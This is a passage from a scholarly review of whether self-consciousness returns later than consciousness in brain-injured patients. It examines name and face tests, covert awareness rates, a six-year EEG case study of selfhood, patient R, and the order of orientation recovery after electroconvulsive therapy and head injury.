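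Even a strong link would not show that self-processing is necessary for consciousness. If it is necessary, a patient without it cannot be conscious, but a patient who has it may still lack something else that consciousness requires. The proposal therefore makes a firmer prediction about patients who show no response on the test, which is that they are not conscious and will not become so unless the ability returns. More than half of these patients recovered. Ferré and colleagues can reply that the ability came back later, or that the test missed it, as it did in five healthy volunteers. Both replies are plausible, but they make the proposal hard to test with this method.

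Brain scans have produced similar results. Demertzi and colleagues review a study of 11 patients who heard a familiar voice say their name. All four minimally conscious patients and six of the seven unresponsive ones showed activity in at least one of three regions near the middle of the brain. In two of the unresponsive patients, the activity included a particular part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and both were minimally conscious three months later. This is encouraging, but two patients are too few to establish a rule. It is also unclear how much of the activity was a response to the name and how much to the voice.

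### Skin responses to one's own face

Emotion makes people's palms sweat slightly, which changes the voltage on the skin. Bagnato, Boccagni and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomic correlates of seeing one's own face*, measured this change in seven patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, eight in the minimally conscious state and 15 healthy people of similar age. They first checked that the patients' brains responded to flashes of light and that their skin responded to an electric shock, so blindness or nerve damage was unlikely to explain a missing response.

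Everyone saw seven images, for five seconds each, in four rounds spread over two days. The images were a chequerboard, an attacking snake, a pencil drawing of a face, Munch's *The Scream*, a smiling stranger, a film star (Brad Pitt or Angelina Jolie) and the person's own face. Patients saw a photograph of themselves from before the injury, which avoids one of the problems with the pictures Wannez and colleagues used.

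Of the seven images, the person's own face produced the largest response in 14 of the 15 healthy people, five of the eight minimally conscious patients and one of the seven unresponsive patients. Chance alone would produce this result in about one person in seven. The unresponsive patients did no better than chance, but the minimally conscious patients did much better.

However, the minimally conscious patients' responses to their own face were reliably larger only than their responses to images without a real face, not than their responses to the stranger or the film star. Bagnato and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been unable to tell their own face from other people's. If so, the results would show that the patients responded to faces but would not show that they recognised themselves.

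The study also does not establish that the two groups of patients respond differently to their own face, because the pattern of responses across the seven images did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.08). Individual results varied widely. Of the five minimally conscious patients whose strongest response was to their own face, one had only a slight response to it, about a hundredth the size of another patient's, and no measurable response to any other image. Bagnato and colleagues think the responses probably reflect different levels of self-awareness, but accept that they cannot rule out unconscious processing of faces.

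### Covert consciousness

Some patients who show no response at the bedside can follow instructions in their heads. One woman's brain activity showed that she was imagining playing tennis when asked to. Following an instruction is much better evidence of consciousness than a brain response to their own name. Some critics suggested that hearing the word "tennis" might set off the activity automatically. The usual reply, which Picolas finds convincing, is that the activity lasts for the full 30 seconds of the task and changes when the instruction changes.

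Scientists have used 25 labels for this condition, including "covert consciousness" and "cognitive motor dissociation" (a dissociation between thinking and moving). In *Consensus on covert awareness*, Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025) surveyed an international panel of experts, who preferred "covert awareness".

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, provide the best-known estimate of how many patients follow commands only in their brain activity. At six centres, they tested 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, using brain scans, electrical recordings or both. Sixty of them (25%) followed commands with their brain activity. Just over half of the 60 were already known to be minimally conscious from behaviour such as following a mirror. Among patients whose behaviour suggested no consciousness at all, the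 published percentages imply a rate of about 20%. Earlier meta-analyses, which Schnakers and colleagues cite, put this rate at 14% to 17%. Some writers nevertheless apply the 25% figure to patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, as *Can she hear me?* does when it says that "up to 1 in 4" are covertly conscious.

The true rate could be higher. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who visibly followed commands or showed comparable abilities, and only 38% of them passed the brain tests. Imagining tennis repeatedly for half a minute at a time takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. If the tests miss most patients who are known to be conscious, they probably also miss many who are conscious but cannot visibly respond.

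But some of the positive results may be false alarms. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published methods for finding covert responses in electrical recordings and ran them on recordings from hospital patients whom nobody had asked to do anything. Seven of the methods classified at most about 7% of these patients as responding, but the other three classified between 14% and 23% that way. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second attempt to rebuild two of the methods gave quite different results. With a statistical correction, one of the three methods with the highest rates had a false-alarm rate below 1% in new patients and still detected nearly all the real responses in a group of stroke patients.

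Gorenshtein and colleagues give the current estimate as 15% to 25% of patients who show no visible response. The rate ranged from 2% to 45% across Bodien's six centres, so the choice of method and patients matters.

Covert consciousness seriously complicates using unresponsive patients as examples of consciousness without self-consciousness. In a study of 54 patients, five could produce the expected brain activity when asked, and one of them answered yes-or-no questions about their own life by using one kind of mental imagery for yes and another for no. To answer a question about brothers, for instance, a patient has to understand that the question is about them and remember something about their family. This is far better evidence of reflective self-consciousness than a larger brain wave after hearing one's own name, and it came from someone who could not communicate at the bedside.

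### Testing for a point of view

Picolas does not think the tennis task tests self-awareness directly. A patient who imagines playing presumably imagines *herself* playing, but she can do so while thinking only about the ball and the racket. He thinks tests that use the patient's name or face do test self-awareness, but only the reflective kind.

His objection may still assume that the tests show more than they do. He treats following one's reflection as a sign of recognising it, but the experiments with photographs give little support for this. If the brain can respond to a name that a person has not consciously heard, the response does not require reflective thought either. Ferré and colleagues classify this response as self-recognition, in Zeman's sense, but also connect it with a "minimal self" that they think consciousness requires. A patient's response to her name might not be evidence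 of either self-recognition or a minimal self.

Picolas instead proposes having minimally conscious patients count balls from their own viewpoint or an on-screen figure's, and separately testing their ability to reflect. He thinks philosophers who hold that minimal self-awareness does not depend on reflection would gain support if some patients showed the brain activity associated with their own viewpoint but showed no ability to reflect. If only patients who could reflect showed the activity, minimal self-awareness might depend on that ability. Picolas leaves open whether these philosophers could accept the second result.

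To get the result that would support them, researchers would need to know that a patient really cannot reflect. Existing tests cannot establish this because they often miss abilities that people plainly have.

The ball-counting task also cannot isolate minimal self-awareness if every experience includes it. A volunteer who works out what the figure on the screen can see is still looking at the screen from where she sits, so she would have minimal self-awareness in both conditions. The difference in brain activity between the conditions therefore could not be what produces it. Researchers would need to compare experiences that have it with experiences that lack it, and on this view none lack it.

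## A six-year recovery followed with EEG

A test with a patient's own name or face shows only one moment in recovery. To see whether self-consciousness returns later than consciousness, researchers would have to follow the same patient for years. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts (2017) came close to this in *Longitudinal Dynamics of 3-Dimensional Components of Selfhood After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, with a young man who had survived a traffic accident. Over six years they recorded his brain's electrical activity nine times with *EEG*, which uses electrodes on the scalp, and compared the recordings with what he could do at the time.

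The man was 19 when the accident left him in a coma, with the lowest possible score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, 3 out of 15. Surgeons removed two blood clots from around his brain. A scan eight days after the accident showed widespread damage to the fibres that connect different parts of the brain, and damage to the brainstem, the left thalamus and much of the left cortex. Doctors put his chance of survival below 1% and thought that if he lived, he would probably never regain consciousness.

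After two and a half weeks his eyes began to open and close, and doctors changed the diagnosis from coma to unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. He went home after 11 months with a diagnosis of minimally conscious state "plus". He had about 12 hours of therapy a week there, including dance lessons. The first EEG took place one year and 11 months after the accident and the last at seven years and 10 months. By then he was living independently, with daily visits from an assistant.

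### Three measures of the self

Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts divide the sense of self into three parts and link each to a group of three electrodes.

| Part | Electrodes | What it is supposed to cover |
|---|---|---|
| "Self" | Front of the head | Having a first-person perspective and being the one who acts or observes |
| "Me" | Back right | Feeling located in one's own body, emotions, memories of one's life |
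| "I" | Back left | Thinking about oneself, inner speech, short-term memory of events involving oneself |

"Self" is close to what philosophers call minimal self-awareness, while "I" is a form of reflective self-consciousness. If the three measures work, they could show whether one returns without the other.

Each measure depends on how closely the signals from a group of electrodes are synchronized. The man rested with his eyes closed for six minutes, and the analysis used only the alpha rhythm, which has 7 to 13 cycles a second and is strong when people rest and let their minds wander. At each electrode, the rhythm stays fairly steady for a while and then changes abruptly in strength. A computer counts how often these changes coincide at different electrodes. The more the count exceeds what chance would produce, the higher the synchrony.

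The researchers then compared the man's synchrony with that of 87 healthy people, adjusting for age:

z = (his synchrony − the healthy average) ÷ the healthy standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much healthy people differ from one another. A z-score of −2 is lower than the scores of about 98% of healthy people. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts counted scores between −1 and 1 as normal, a strict standard, since about one healthy person in three would fall outside that range.

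### The nine recordings

The paper gives exact scores for the first three recordings and shows the others on a graph.

| Time since the accident | "Me" | "Self" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year 11 months | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.0 |
| 3 years | −0.9 | −2.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 years 6 months | −0.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| 4 years | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| 4 years 7 months | Improving | Improving | Improving |
| 5 years 2 months | Normal | Normal | Normal |
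| 5 years 7 months and 6 years 3 months | Normal, slightly lower | Normal, slightly lower | Normal, slightly lower |
| 7 years 10 months | Improved further | Improved further | Improved further |

At the first recording, the man could chat for short periods in an automatic, sociable way. He said his body and movements did not feel like his own. He could not remember events from his life, had trouble recognising friends and relatives, and did not see his condition as a medical problem. His short-term memory lasted about a minute.

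By three years, his body felt like his own again and he could start movements himself. Memories from before the accident were coming back, and he understood that it had happened and how it had affected him. His "Me" and "I" scores were normal, but the abilities linked to them were still well below normal. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts suggest that connections in the brain have to recover before a patient can relearn the skills that depend on them. This is plausible, but it means that a normal score does not show that the ability is back.

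Six months later, the "I" score fell sharply while the other two were normal. The man's short-term memory got worse, he mixed up recent events and lost track of whose things were whose, and his speech became less fluent. In a standard test, he took 28 minutes to name 17 of 60 pictures. This is the case's best evidence for the three-part model, because only one score fell and most of the abilities that declined were linked to it.

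At four years, all three scores fell. An area of skull about 10 by 15 centimetres on the left side of the man's head had deteriorated, and surgeons spent about seven hours rebuilding it. He lost some control over his movements and no longer reliably knew who he was or the date. Either the skull problem or the long operation could have caused this decline. The damaged bone might also have distorted the EEG, though that would not explain why the man got worse. According to the paper, his original skull surgery did not affect any electrode position, but neighbouring electrodes are only about seven centimetres apart, so an area this large would probably lie under at least one of them.

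A little over a year later, all three scores were normal for the first time. He could concentrate normally, feel in control of his body and reflect on his condition. At the last recording, he named 40 of the 60 pictures in 11 minutes. He could also judge how alert he was and plan his work around it.

### Whether he was minimally conscious at the start

The man had probably left the minimally conscious state before the first recording, although Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts describe him as progressing from that state to full self-awareness. He often misused objects, but functional communication alone is enough to show that a patient has emerged, and he could hold a short conversation. He could also say that his body did not feel like his own, which is quite a subtle thing to communicate. He had already scored 14 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale when he left hospital, and that score requires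 at least confused conversation. His disorientation, poor attention and one-minute memory fit the confused phase after a head injury better than the minimally conscious state.

The EEG sessions suggest the same thing. After each one, the researchers asked the man whether he had managed to relax and do nothing in particular, and they kept only the sessions in which he thought he had. They kept the first session, so even then he must have answered a question about his own mental activity. But his memory lasted only about a minute, so he could hardly vouch for all six minutes of the session.

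This makes the man a poor example of consciousness without self-consciousness. To report that his body did not feel like his own, he had to think of himself as the person whose body it was. He lacked insight into his injury and much of his autobiographical self, but he could apparently still refer to himself and describe how he felt. The ability he had lost was closer to what Zeman calls self-detection. However, the paper does not quote him or identify who asked him, and a confused patient might simply agree with a leading question. If he had a period of experience without any reflection, it was probably during his months in hospital, before these recordings began.

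### How far to trust the three measures

One patient cannot show how recovery usually goes, and this man was unusual even before his accident. He spoke five languages and had won international performing arts competitions. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts speculate that such varied skills made his brain more resilient.

They also acknowledge that nobody assessed him with a standard scale of selfhood. They relied on medical reports and on notes by nurses and family, who also rated seven of his abilities from 0 to 10. The raters did not know that anyone would compare the scores with the EEG, which reduces the risk of bias. But the ratings covered only communication, movement, language and memory, and not ownership of the body, agency or insight, which the model is about.

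The ratings give some support for separating "I" from "Self" and "Me", because only "I" scores rose and fell with language and short-term memory. But "Self" and "Me" scores correlated with the same four ratings: communication, motor response, motor coordination and long-term memory. The ratings therefore give no reason to think that the front electrodes track a first-person perspective and the back right ones track the body. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts say that "Self" had the more global correlations, but each of the three measures correlated with four ratings.

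Correlations of this kind are also easy to find in a patient who is getting better, because most things improve together, and with only nine recordings they could easily arise by chance. The average of the three scores correlated at 0.57 with a standard measure of independence in daily life. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts call this significant, but with nine pairs of values the p-value should be about 0.11. They dismiss the possible influence of the man's two medicines because neither correlated significantly with synchrony, yet one of those correlations was 0.5, not much lower. In their favour, a standard clinical grading of his EEG also improved over the six years but did not track the synchrony scores, so these scores were not just measuring a general return to normal.

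Another weakness is how the researchers sorted his symptoms. When the man regained his sense of who he was at three years, they counted it as a "Self" ability, but when he lost it again at four years, they counted it as an "I" ability. Having more freedom to sort symptoms after the fact makes it easier to find a match with the brain scores.

The best evidence for the labels comes from an earlier experiment described in *Contemplating on the Nature of Selfhood in DoC Patients* (Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts, 2023). Experienced meditators deliberately strengthened or weakened each of the three aspects of their sense of self, and synchrony in the matching group of electrodes rose or fell. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts see this as proof of a causal link that lets them infer a patient's experience from the EEG. But even if weakening the sense of self lowers "Self" synchrony, low synchrony in a patient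 could have other causes, especially when the brain is badly damaged. They also say that rigorous research with the model in such patients is largely lacking.

One can at least check whether the man's scores changed by more than measurement error. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts (2026), in *Trait-Like Stability of Selfhood Triumvirate and its Constituent Aspects*, compared two EEGs from each of 85 adults in stable health, recorded about three to 31 months apart. On a scale where 1 means perfect repeatability, "Self" scored 0.84, "I" 0.71 and "Me" 0.66. They conclude that only the "Self" score is precise enough to detect subtle changes within one person.

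But chance alone is unlikely to explain the biggest changes in the young man's scores. If the 2017 z-scores were about as repeatable as those of the 85 adults, a stable person's "I" score would usually stay within 1.5 points of the previous one, and a "Me" score within 1.6. His "I" score dropped by 3.6 points between three years and three and a half, and his "Me" score had risen by 3.4 the year before. "Self" rose in two steps of 1.1 and 1.2 points, but a stable person's score might vary by about 1.1, so it is less certain when "Self" became normal. All these scores may fluctuate more after a severe brain injury than they did in the 85 adults, who were healthy or had conditions such as high blood pressure or depression.

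Nearly all the evidence for the model comes from Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts and their collaborators. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts co-founded BM-Science, the centre in Finland where they work, which develops this kind of EEG analysis. No independent group has yet followed a patient in the same way.

### Whether self-awareness returns first

In a later review, *Self, Me, or I?*, Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts (2025) say that the return of self-consciousness is often the first critical step in recovering mental abilities, and that it makes the recovery of more specialised ones possible. If so, the order of recovery in patients would be very different from the order of development in children, who come to recognise themselves long after they gain many other skills.

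Their 2023 paper makes the same claim without the word "often". It cites Rudrauf's 2014 review, *Structure-Function Relationships behind the Phenomenon of Cognitive Resilience in Neurology*, which uses simple computational models to study how normal abilities can survive brain damage. Evidence that abilities can survive an injury is at best indirect support for a claim about the order in which lost abilities return.

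If "self-awareness" includes knowing one's own deficits, the claim is wrong for many patients. *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* notes that impaired self-awareness can last for more than five years, or for life. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* reports that awareness of deficits tends to improve gradually, and that it improves sooner for thinking and behaviour than for emotions and social life. The claim is more plausible if it concerns only the basic "Self", which Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts regard as the foundation of the other two parts.

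Even this version fits the young man's recovery badly. At three years his "Me" and "I" scores were normal, but "Self" was still 2.1 standard deviations below average and took another six months to reach the normal range. *Self, Me, or I?* cites his case as support for the special role of "Self" but does not discuss the fact that "Self" recovered last. He also regained at least some language, enough to chat, before he regained any sense of being in charge of his actions.

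Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts could reply that a basic self needs only a certain amount of synchrony, not a normal amount. According to their account of his symptoms, the man had regained a first-person perspective by three years, although his "Self" score was still low. But by then he had also regained ownership of his body and insight into his injury, so his symptoms don't show that the first-person perspective returned first. And until someone specifies how much synchrony is enough, no patient's scores could be evidence against this reply.

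Other evidence suggests that "Self" matters for recovery. Among patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, those who later regained consciousness had stronger "Self" synchrony three months after injury than those who did not. But the comparison covered only three case reports, and a signal that predicts recovery need not be the first thing to recover.

In their 2025 review, Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts give another order for childhood. "Me" begins to form before birth, "Self" at about two years and "I" at four or five. They also say that without "Self", there is nobody to whom an experience is happening. Together, these claims imply that when a one-year-old bangs her forehead, nobody feels the pain. They do not draw this conclusion, and few people would accept it. They could avoid it by saying that the "Self" that starts at two is more advanced than the one every experience needs, but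 then a single measure could not represent both.

### Patient R and the front of the brain

If the front of the brain supports the basic self, people who lose the relevant part of it should lose their sense of self. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) is a study of R, a 57-year-old man who had suffered severe brain damage from a herpes infection in 1980. He had lost about 90% of his insula, which helps to register the state of the body, and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in emotion and in monitoring one's own actions. The infection had also destroyed all of the right medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, and part of the left. According to various theories, one or another of these regions was essential to self-awareness.

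R had normal intelligence but could form almost no new lasting memories. He passed the mirror mark test, wiping black eye shadow off his nose and wondering aloud how it had got there. He then looked through 32 photographs, half of which included him, and picked himself out without a mistake on two consecutive days. When the researchers cropped the same pictures to show only faces, without hair or clothes, he recognised himself in only eight of 16, though he never mistook anyone else for himself. He also failed to recognise his sister, so the trouble may have been partly with faces in general.

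He also seemed to know which actions were his own. In one task, he used a mouse to move a box on a screen while the computer took away his control for part of the time. He reported less control when he had less, and his ratings matched those of healthy people. Like most people, he felt more ticklish when an experimenter tickled him than when he tickled himself.

R's self-knowledge had gaps. He had lost his sense of smell but insisted that it was fine. When he sniffed a lemon blindfolded, he could not identify it, but once he saw it, he said he could smell it. He described himself as introverted, while his mother and sister found him outgoing. Philippi and colleagues suspect that he still pictured himself as he had been before his illness. Even so, he was plainly self-conscious in the reflective sense, since he knew that his memory was bad, joked about it and could discuss what it means to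 have a self.

Decades had passed since R's infection, so other parts of his brain might have taken over from the damaged ones. Philippi and colleagues reply that, according to informal reports from caregivers, his basic self-awareness already seemed intact within two weeks. They add that if other regions can take over, the damaged ones are not strictly necessary. So R's case is strong evidence that a person can recognise himself and know his own actions without most of these three regions.

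R's case is weaker evidence against the "Self" measure. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts say that the front electrodes pick up activity from areas above and behind the worst of R's damage. At least some of these areas were intact in R, including the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. Nobody has reported his "Self" synchrony, and it might be normal.

But this defence creates a problem, because Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts treat the front electrodes as measuring part of the default mode network, and much of the research linking that network to the self concerns the medial prefrontal cortex. R had lost most of that region, and scans showed almost no remaining connection between it and the back of the network. If "Self" depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, R should have had serious trouble with agency and self-recognition, but he did not. If it depends on the areas he kept,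 research on the medial prefrontal cortex gives little reason to locate the self in those areas.

In 2025, Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts cited R as a sign of how well self-consciousness withstands brain damage. Philippi and colleagues think it arises from interactions among many regions, including the brainstem, the thalamus and the cortex near the midline at the back of the brain. R's infection largely spared these three regions. The young man's injuries fit this suggestion fairly well. His accident damaged his brainstem, left thalamus and connections throughout his brain, and he took years to recover abilities that R seemed to have within two weeks. But the two men had very different conditions, and the accident also damaged part of the young man's frontal midline, so the comparison cannot show which injury made the difference.

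## The return of orientation: person, then place, then time

Nine EEG recordings over six years can capture only a few moments of a recovery. Electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, lets researchers watch a much faster recovery from start to finish. Doctors put the patient under a general anaesthetic and pass a current through the head for a few seconds, which sets off a seizure lasting about a minute. The patient wakes confused and is usually oriented again within an hour. She may have the treatment twice a week, so researchers can watch the same person recover many times.

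### Recovery after electroconvulsive therapy

In *Restoration of postictal cortical activity after electroconvulsive therapy*, Stuiver, Pottkämper and colleagues (2024) followed 32 patients through 272 treatments at a hospital in Arnhem, the Netherlands. Staff asked five questions before each treatment and every five minutes after it, and the researchers noted when the patient first answered each one correctly. When two questions tested the same type of orientation, they averaged the two times.

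| Orientation | Questions | Median time to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Name, birthday | 24.0 minutes |
| Place | Name of the hospital | 28.6 minutes |
| Time | Age, day of the week | 33.0 minutes |

Nineteen patients (61%) followed exactly this order, and none regained time first. The others may have regained place before person, or two types of orientation in the same round of questions. The gaps between the medians are slightly shorter than the five minutes between rounds, so the order could easily be missed after a single treatment. Patients also differed much more in how long they took to regain time than person, with the middle half of the results spanning about 19 minutes for time and five for person.

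The researchers also recorded the patients' EEG and compared the strength of the alpha rhythm with that of much slower delta waves. Delta waves dominated straight after the seizure. The balance then shifted back, fastest at about 29 minutes on average, when many patients were regaining orientation. Patients whose EEG recovered later also took longer to answer the questions. Most patients could answer everything within the hour, but nobody's EEG had returned to its earlier balance by then.

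Stuiver, Tewarie and colleagues (2026), in *Corticothalamic dynamics during postictal recovery of self-orientation after electroconvulsive therapy*, used 345 recordings from the same trial to study the brain at the point when patients regained orientation to person. They fitted a mathematical model of the cortex and thalamus to each minute of the EEG. The model estimates *gains*, which describe how strongly one group of nerve cells responds to signals from another:

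gain = S′ × μ

Here μ is the strength of the connection, and S′ is how steeply the receiving cells' firing rate rises with their voltage. The researchers combined the gains into three measures.

| Measure | Average change over the first hour | Value when orientation to person returned | Standard deviation between patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the cortex to its own signals | −0.11 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
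| Feedback between cortex and thalamus (negative means that it dampens the cortex) | +0.05 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Responsiveness within the thalamus | +0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

According to the model, the cortex was highly responsive just after the seizure, but the thalamus was suppressing it, and this suppression eased over the next hour. Patients regained orientation to person at similar model values whether they did so quickly or slowly. Stuiver and colleagues suggest that the brain has to reach a particular working state before this orientation can return.

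The evidence for such a state is fairly weak. The values just after the seizure, at the return of orientation and at the end of the hour overlapped substantially. The differences between patients were also sizeable compared with the total change. For the feedback between cortex and thalamus, the standard deviation was more than half the average change over the hour. The model also estimates thalamic activity indirectly, from electrodes on the scalp.

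The 2026 paper warns against treating orientation to person as a direct measure of experience. A patient could have experiences before she can understand and answer a question. So a typical patient was conscious by 24 minutes, and she may have become conscious much earlier.

Some patients were probably conscious before they regained orientation to person. In the 2024 study, doctors gave the sedative midazolam after 101 of the 272 treatments, when a patient was so restless, agitated or anxious that she needed sedation or restraint. Anxiety is an experience, so if a patient was anxious before she could give her name, she was conscious before she was oriented to person. But the study did not record when the distress began or when patients first responded to a command, so it cannot show how long this phase lasted. Midazolam may also have lengthened it, since patients who received the drug took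 about four minutes longer to regain orientation to person.

### The slower sequence after a head injury

Recovery from a severe head injury takes weeks or months, but the order is similar. *Cognitive rehabilitation following traumatic brain injury* (Freire, Coelho and colleagues, 2011) reports that patients typically regain orientation to person before they know where they are or what has happened to them, and orientation to time last. Stuiver and colleagues cite a 1990 study by High, Levin and Gary that found orientation returned in the order of person, place and time after head injuries. They also note that people with dementia tend to lose the three in reverse order.

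*Natural history of recovery from brain injury after prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2009) gives an idea of how long the confused phase lasts. It reviewed the hospital records of 36 patients in a rehabilitation programme for people recovering slowly. Those admitted with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome emerged from the minimally conscious state after an average of 16 weeks and stopped being confused after 30. For those admitted in the minimally conscious state, the averages were about seven and 11.5 weeks. These averages suggest that confusion lasted about 14 weeks in the first group and four in the second, but the estimates are rough because 72% of the patients emerged and only 58% stopped being confused. Even so, many people spend weeks able to communicate or use objects without being fully oriented.

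The end of this phase can be difficult to identify. By the traditional definition, post-traumatic amnesia lasts until the patient has continuous memory again. Schacter and Crovitz (1977) describe "islands" of apparently normal memory, after which the amnesia returns. A patient who remembers her sister's visit on Tuesday may remember nothing from Wednesday. They also quote a description of post-traumatic amnesia as a measure of "impaired consciousness", not of unconsciousness. A later gap in the patient's memory does not mean that she felt nothing at the time, or that she could not think about herself.

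Clinicians therefore test patients repeatedly instead of relying on what they remember afterwards. The best-known test is the *Galveston Orientation and Amnesia Test*, which has questions about person, place and time, and about the last events before the injury and the first after it. In their paper of the same name, Levin, O'Donnell and Grossman set its normal range from the scores of 50 people who had recovered from a mild head injury.

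The test deducts far more points for errors about the date than about the patient's name, with up to 30 for a wrong year and only two for a wrong name. A common cut-off for disorientation is more than 24 error points, so a patient who puts the year three years too early is classed as disoriented on that answer alone, while one who gets only her own name wrong is not. The test is useful for tracking confusion, but its total score is a poor measure of whether someone has lost her sense of who she is.

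The *Confusion Assessment Protocol* combines the Galveston test with other measures to look for seven symptoms.

| Symptom | When it counts as present |
|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment | 18 points or fewer on short tests of attention, memory and other abilities |
| Disorientation | More than 24 error points on the Galveston test |
| Agitation | More than 17 points on the Agitated Behavior Scale |
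| Fluctuation | Symptoms vary over minutes or hours |
| Disturbed sleep at night | Moderate or severe disruption |
| Low arousal by day | Difficulty staying awake and alert |
| Psychotic-type symptoms | Hallucinations, delusions or disorganised thinking, for example |

A patient counts as confused if she has four of these symptoms, or three including disorientation. Five symptoms make the confusion moderate, and six or seven make it severe.

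Ferri and colleagues tested an Italian translation on 42 patients in Rome. Two raters examined each patient within six hours, and one of them repeated the examination the next day. The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For disorientation, kappa was 0.77 between the two raters on the same day but 0.55 between one rater's results on consecutive days. That rater found 88% of patients disoriented on the first day and 74% on the second.

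Ferri and colleagues think that the patients themselves changed overnight, which is plausible because fluctuation is a core feature of the condition. Some may also have remembered answers from the day before. Either way, one failed examination does not show that a patient lacks an ability throughout this phase.

The protocol also doesn't specifically measure whether patients are unaware of their condition. The Orientation Log, another common test, comes closer because it covers "circumstance" as well as place and time, according to TBIMS, a network of American brain injury centres. Patients have to know that something such as a crash or stroke has happened to them, and what effect it has had. A correct answer scores three points if it comes unprompted and two if the patient needs a logical cue.

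### What "person first" shows

The questions about person are the easiest orientation questions, so patients who can say who they are before they can say where they are have not necessarily regained self-consciousness before an understanding of the world around them. That order would be surprising, because in childhood self-recognition comes long after babies begin to explore their surroundings.

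Most adults have had the same name since birth and have given it thousands of times. Someone who answers "Maria" when asked her name may be giving a well-practised reply without thinking about herself, much as a toddler can say "Jennifer" to her image on a screen. The name of the hospital is less familiar, and the date changes every day. Any injury that affects recent memories more than old ones would leave a patient able to give her name but not the date, even if it had no particular effect on her sense of self.

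The two groups of patients may also struggle with place and time for different reasons. Those in Arnhem had usually named the hospital correctly before the treatment, so they only had to retrieve the name again. The researchers excluded this question from the results of any patient who had failed it beforehand. Someone who arrives unconscious in an ambulance never knew which hospital she was in, so she has to learn the name and remember it, which patients in post-traumatic amnesia find hard.

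Memory also explains some of patients' mistakes. In *Neuropsychological aspects of disorientation*, Daniel, Crovitz and Weiner (1987) asked patients 12 questions before and after electroconvulsive therapy. Patients tended to give an age that was too young and a year that was too early, as though their most recent years had not happened. In a similar example from TBIMS, a rehabilitation patient might say it is 1985 when it is 1999. For most patients this error shrinks as they recover, though in rare cases a person's sense of the date stays fixed for years.

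Patients' mistakes about their own age suggest that personal facts don't come back first simply because they are personal. If they did, a patient's age should come back with her name, but patients get their age wrong in the same way as the year. The Arnhem study counted age as a question about time and averaged it with the day of the week, so the published figures don't show which of the two came back first.

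Daniel and colleagues also found that the answers to different questions returned at different times, so patients could contradict themselves. For instance, a woman might give her correct year of birth and the correct current year but the wrong age. This would be hard to explain if a patient's whole sense of herself returned at once. Daniel and colleagues conclude that the labels "person", "place" and "time" usefully describe the order in which orientation returns, but that memory will probably explain it better.

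Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since many people with severe head injuries can remember a few pictures from one test to the next before they know the date. Keeping track of time also takes attention and reasoning. For example, a patient who notices Christmas decorations still has to work out what month it is.

Researchers could test whether the self is special by comparing personal and impersonal facts that are equally familiar. They could ask a patient for her name and birthday, and also for the capital of her country and the date of Christmas. They could then ask for her age and the name of the current prime minister, both of which change. If she recalled her name well before the capital, and her age before the prime minister, personal facts would seem to have an advantage. If she recalled old facts before recent ones, whether or not they were about her, orientation to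 person would return first mostly because it depends on older facts.

A patient who gives her name may well understand that "your name" means hers, and one who volunteers that she is Maria and wants her husband is doing more than reciting. But a correct name isn't enough to establish self-consciousness. The man who thinks he is at work five weeks after his motorcycle crash can presumably give his name too, although he is badly wrong about his present life.

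On the Rancho Los Amigos scale, which Freire and colleagues describe, this wider knowledge returns gradually. At the fourth level, patients are confused and frightened and want to eat, to be free of pain or to go home. This is good evidence that they are conscious, but a person can want to go home without reflecting on the wish. At the fifth level, they still do not know why they are in hospital. At the sixth, they usually know the month and year and that an injury put them in hospital, but they expect to be fine as soon as they get home. So a patient can be oriented to person, place and time before she has much insight into her deficits.

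The most important period for the argument from timelines is between a patient's first experience and her first sign of knowing who she is. The order of person, place and time describes only what happens after this period. If a patient cannot yet give her name, evidence of fear or pain would support premise 1, that she is conscious. But premise 2, that she is not self-conscious, would still rest on her failure to say who she is.

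### Yes/no questions as a test of emergence

Doctors can avoid some of the difficulty of speech by asking questions that need only a nod, and they use such questions to decide whether a patient has emerged from the minimally conscious state. *Serial measurement of Wessex Head Injury Matrix in the diagnosis of patients* gives the usual standard for communication as six correct answers out of six on two consecutive occasions. Patients can also show that they have emerged by using two different objects correctly. *Mindsight* lists typical questions from the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, such as "Am I touching my ear?" These are fairer than questions about the date because the patient can see the answer.

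Giacino, Ashwal and colleagues (2002), in *The minimally conscious state*, found too little data for evidence-based guidelines, so they defined the condition by consensus. The standard was therefore not based on measurements of what recovering patients can do, and two later studies from a rehabilitation centre in Mississippi suggest that it may be too high.

The first, *Serial yes/no reliability after traumatic brain injury* (Nakase-Richardson, Yablon and colleagues, 2008), tested 336 responsive patients at least once a week. Patients gave inaccurate yes/no answers in 767 of 1,434 assessments (53%). Seventy-five patients (22%) never became consistently accurate during their stay. Confused patients were more likely to make mistakes, as were those who had arrived in the minimally conscious state and since improved.

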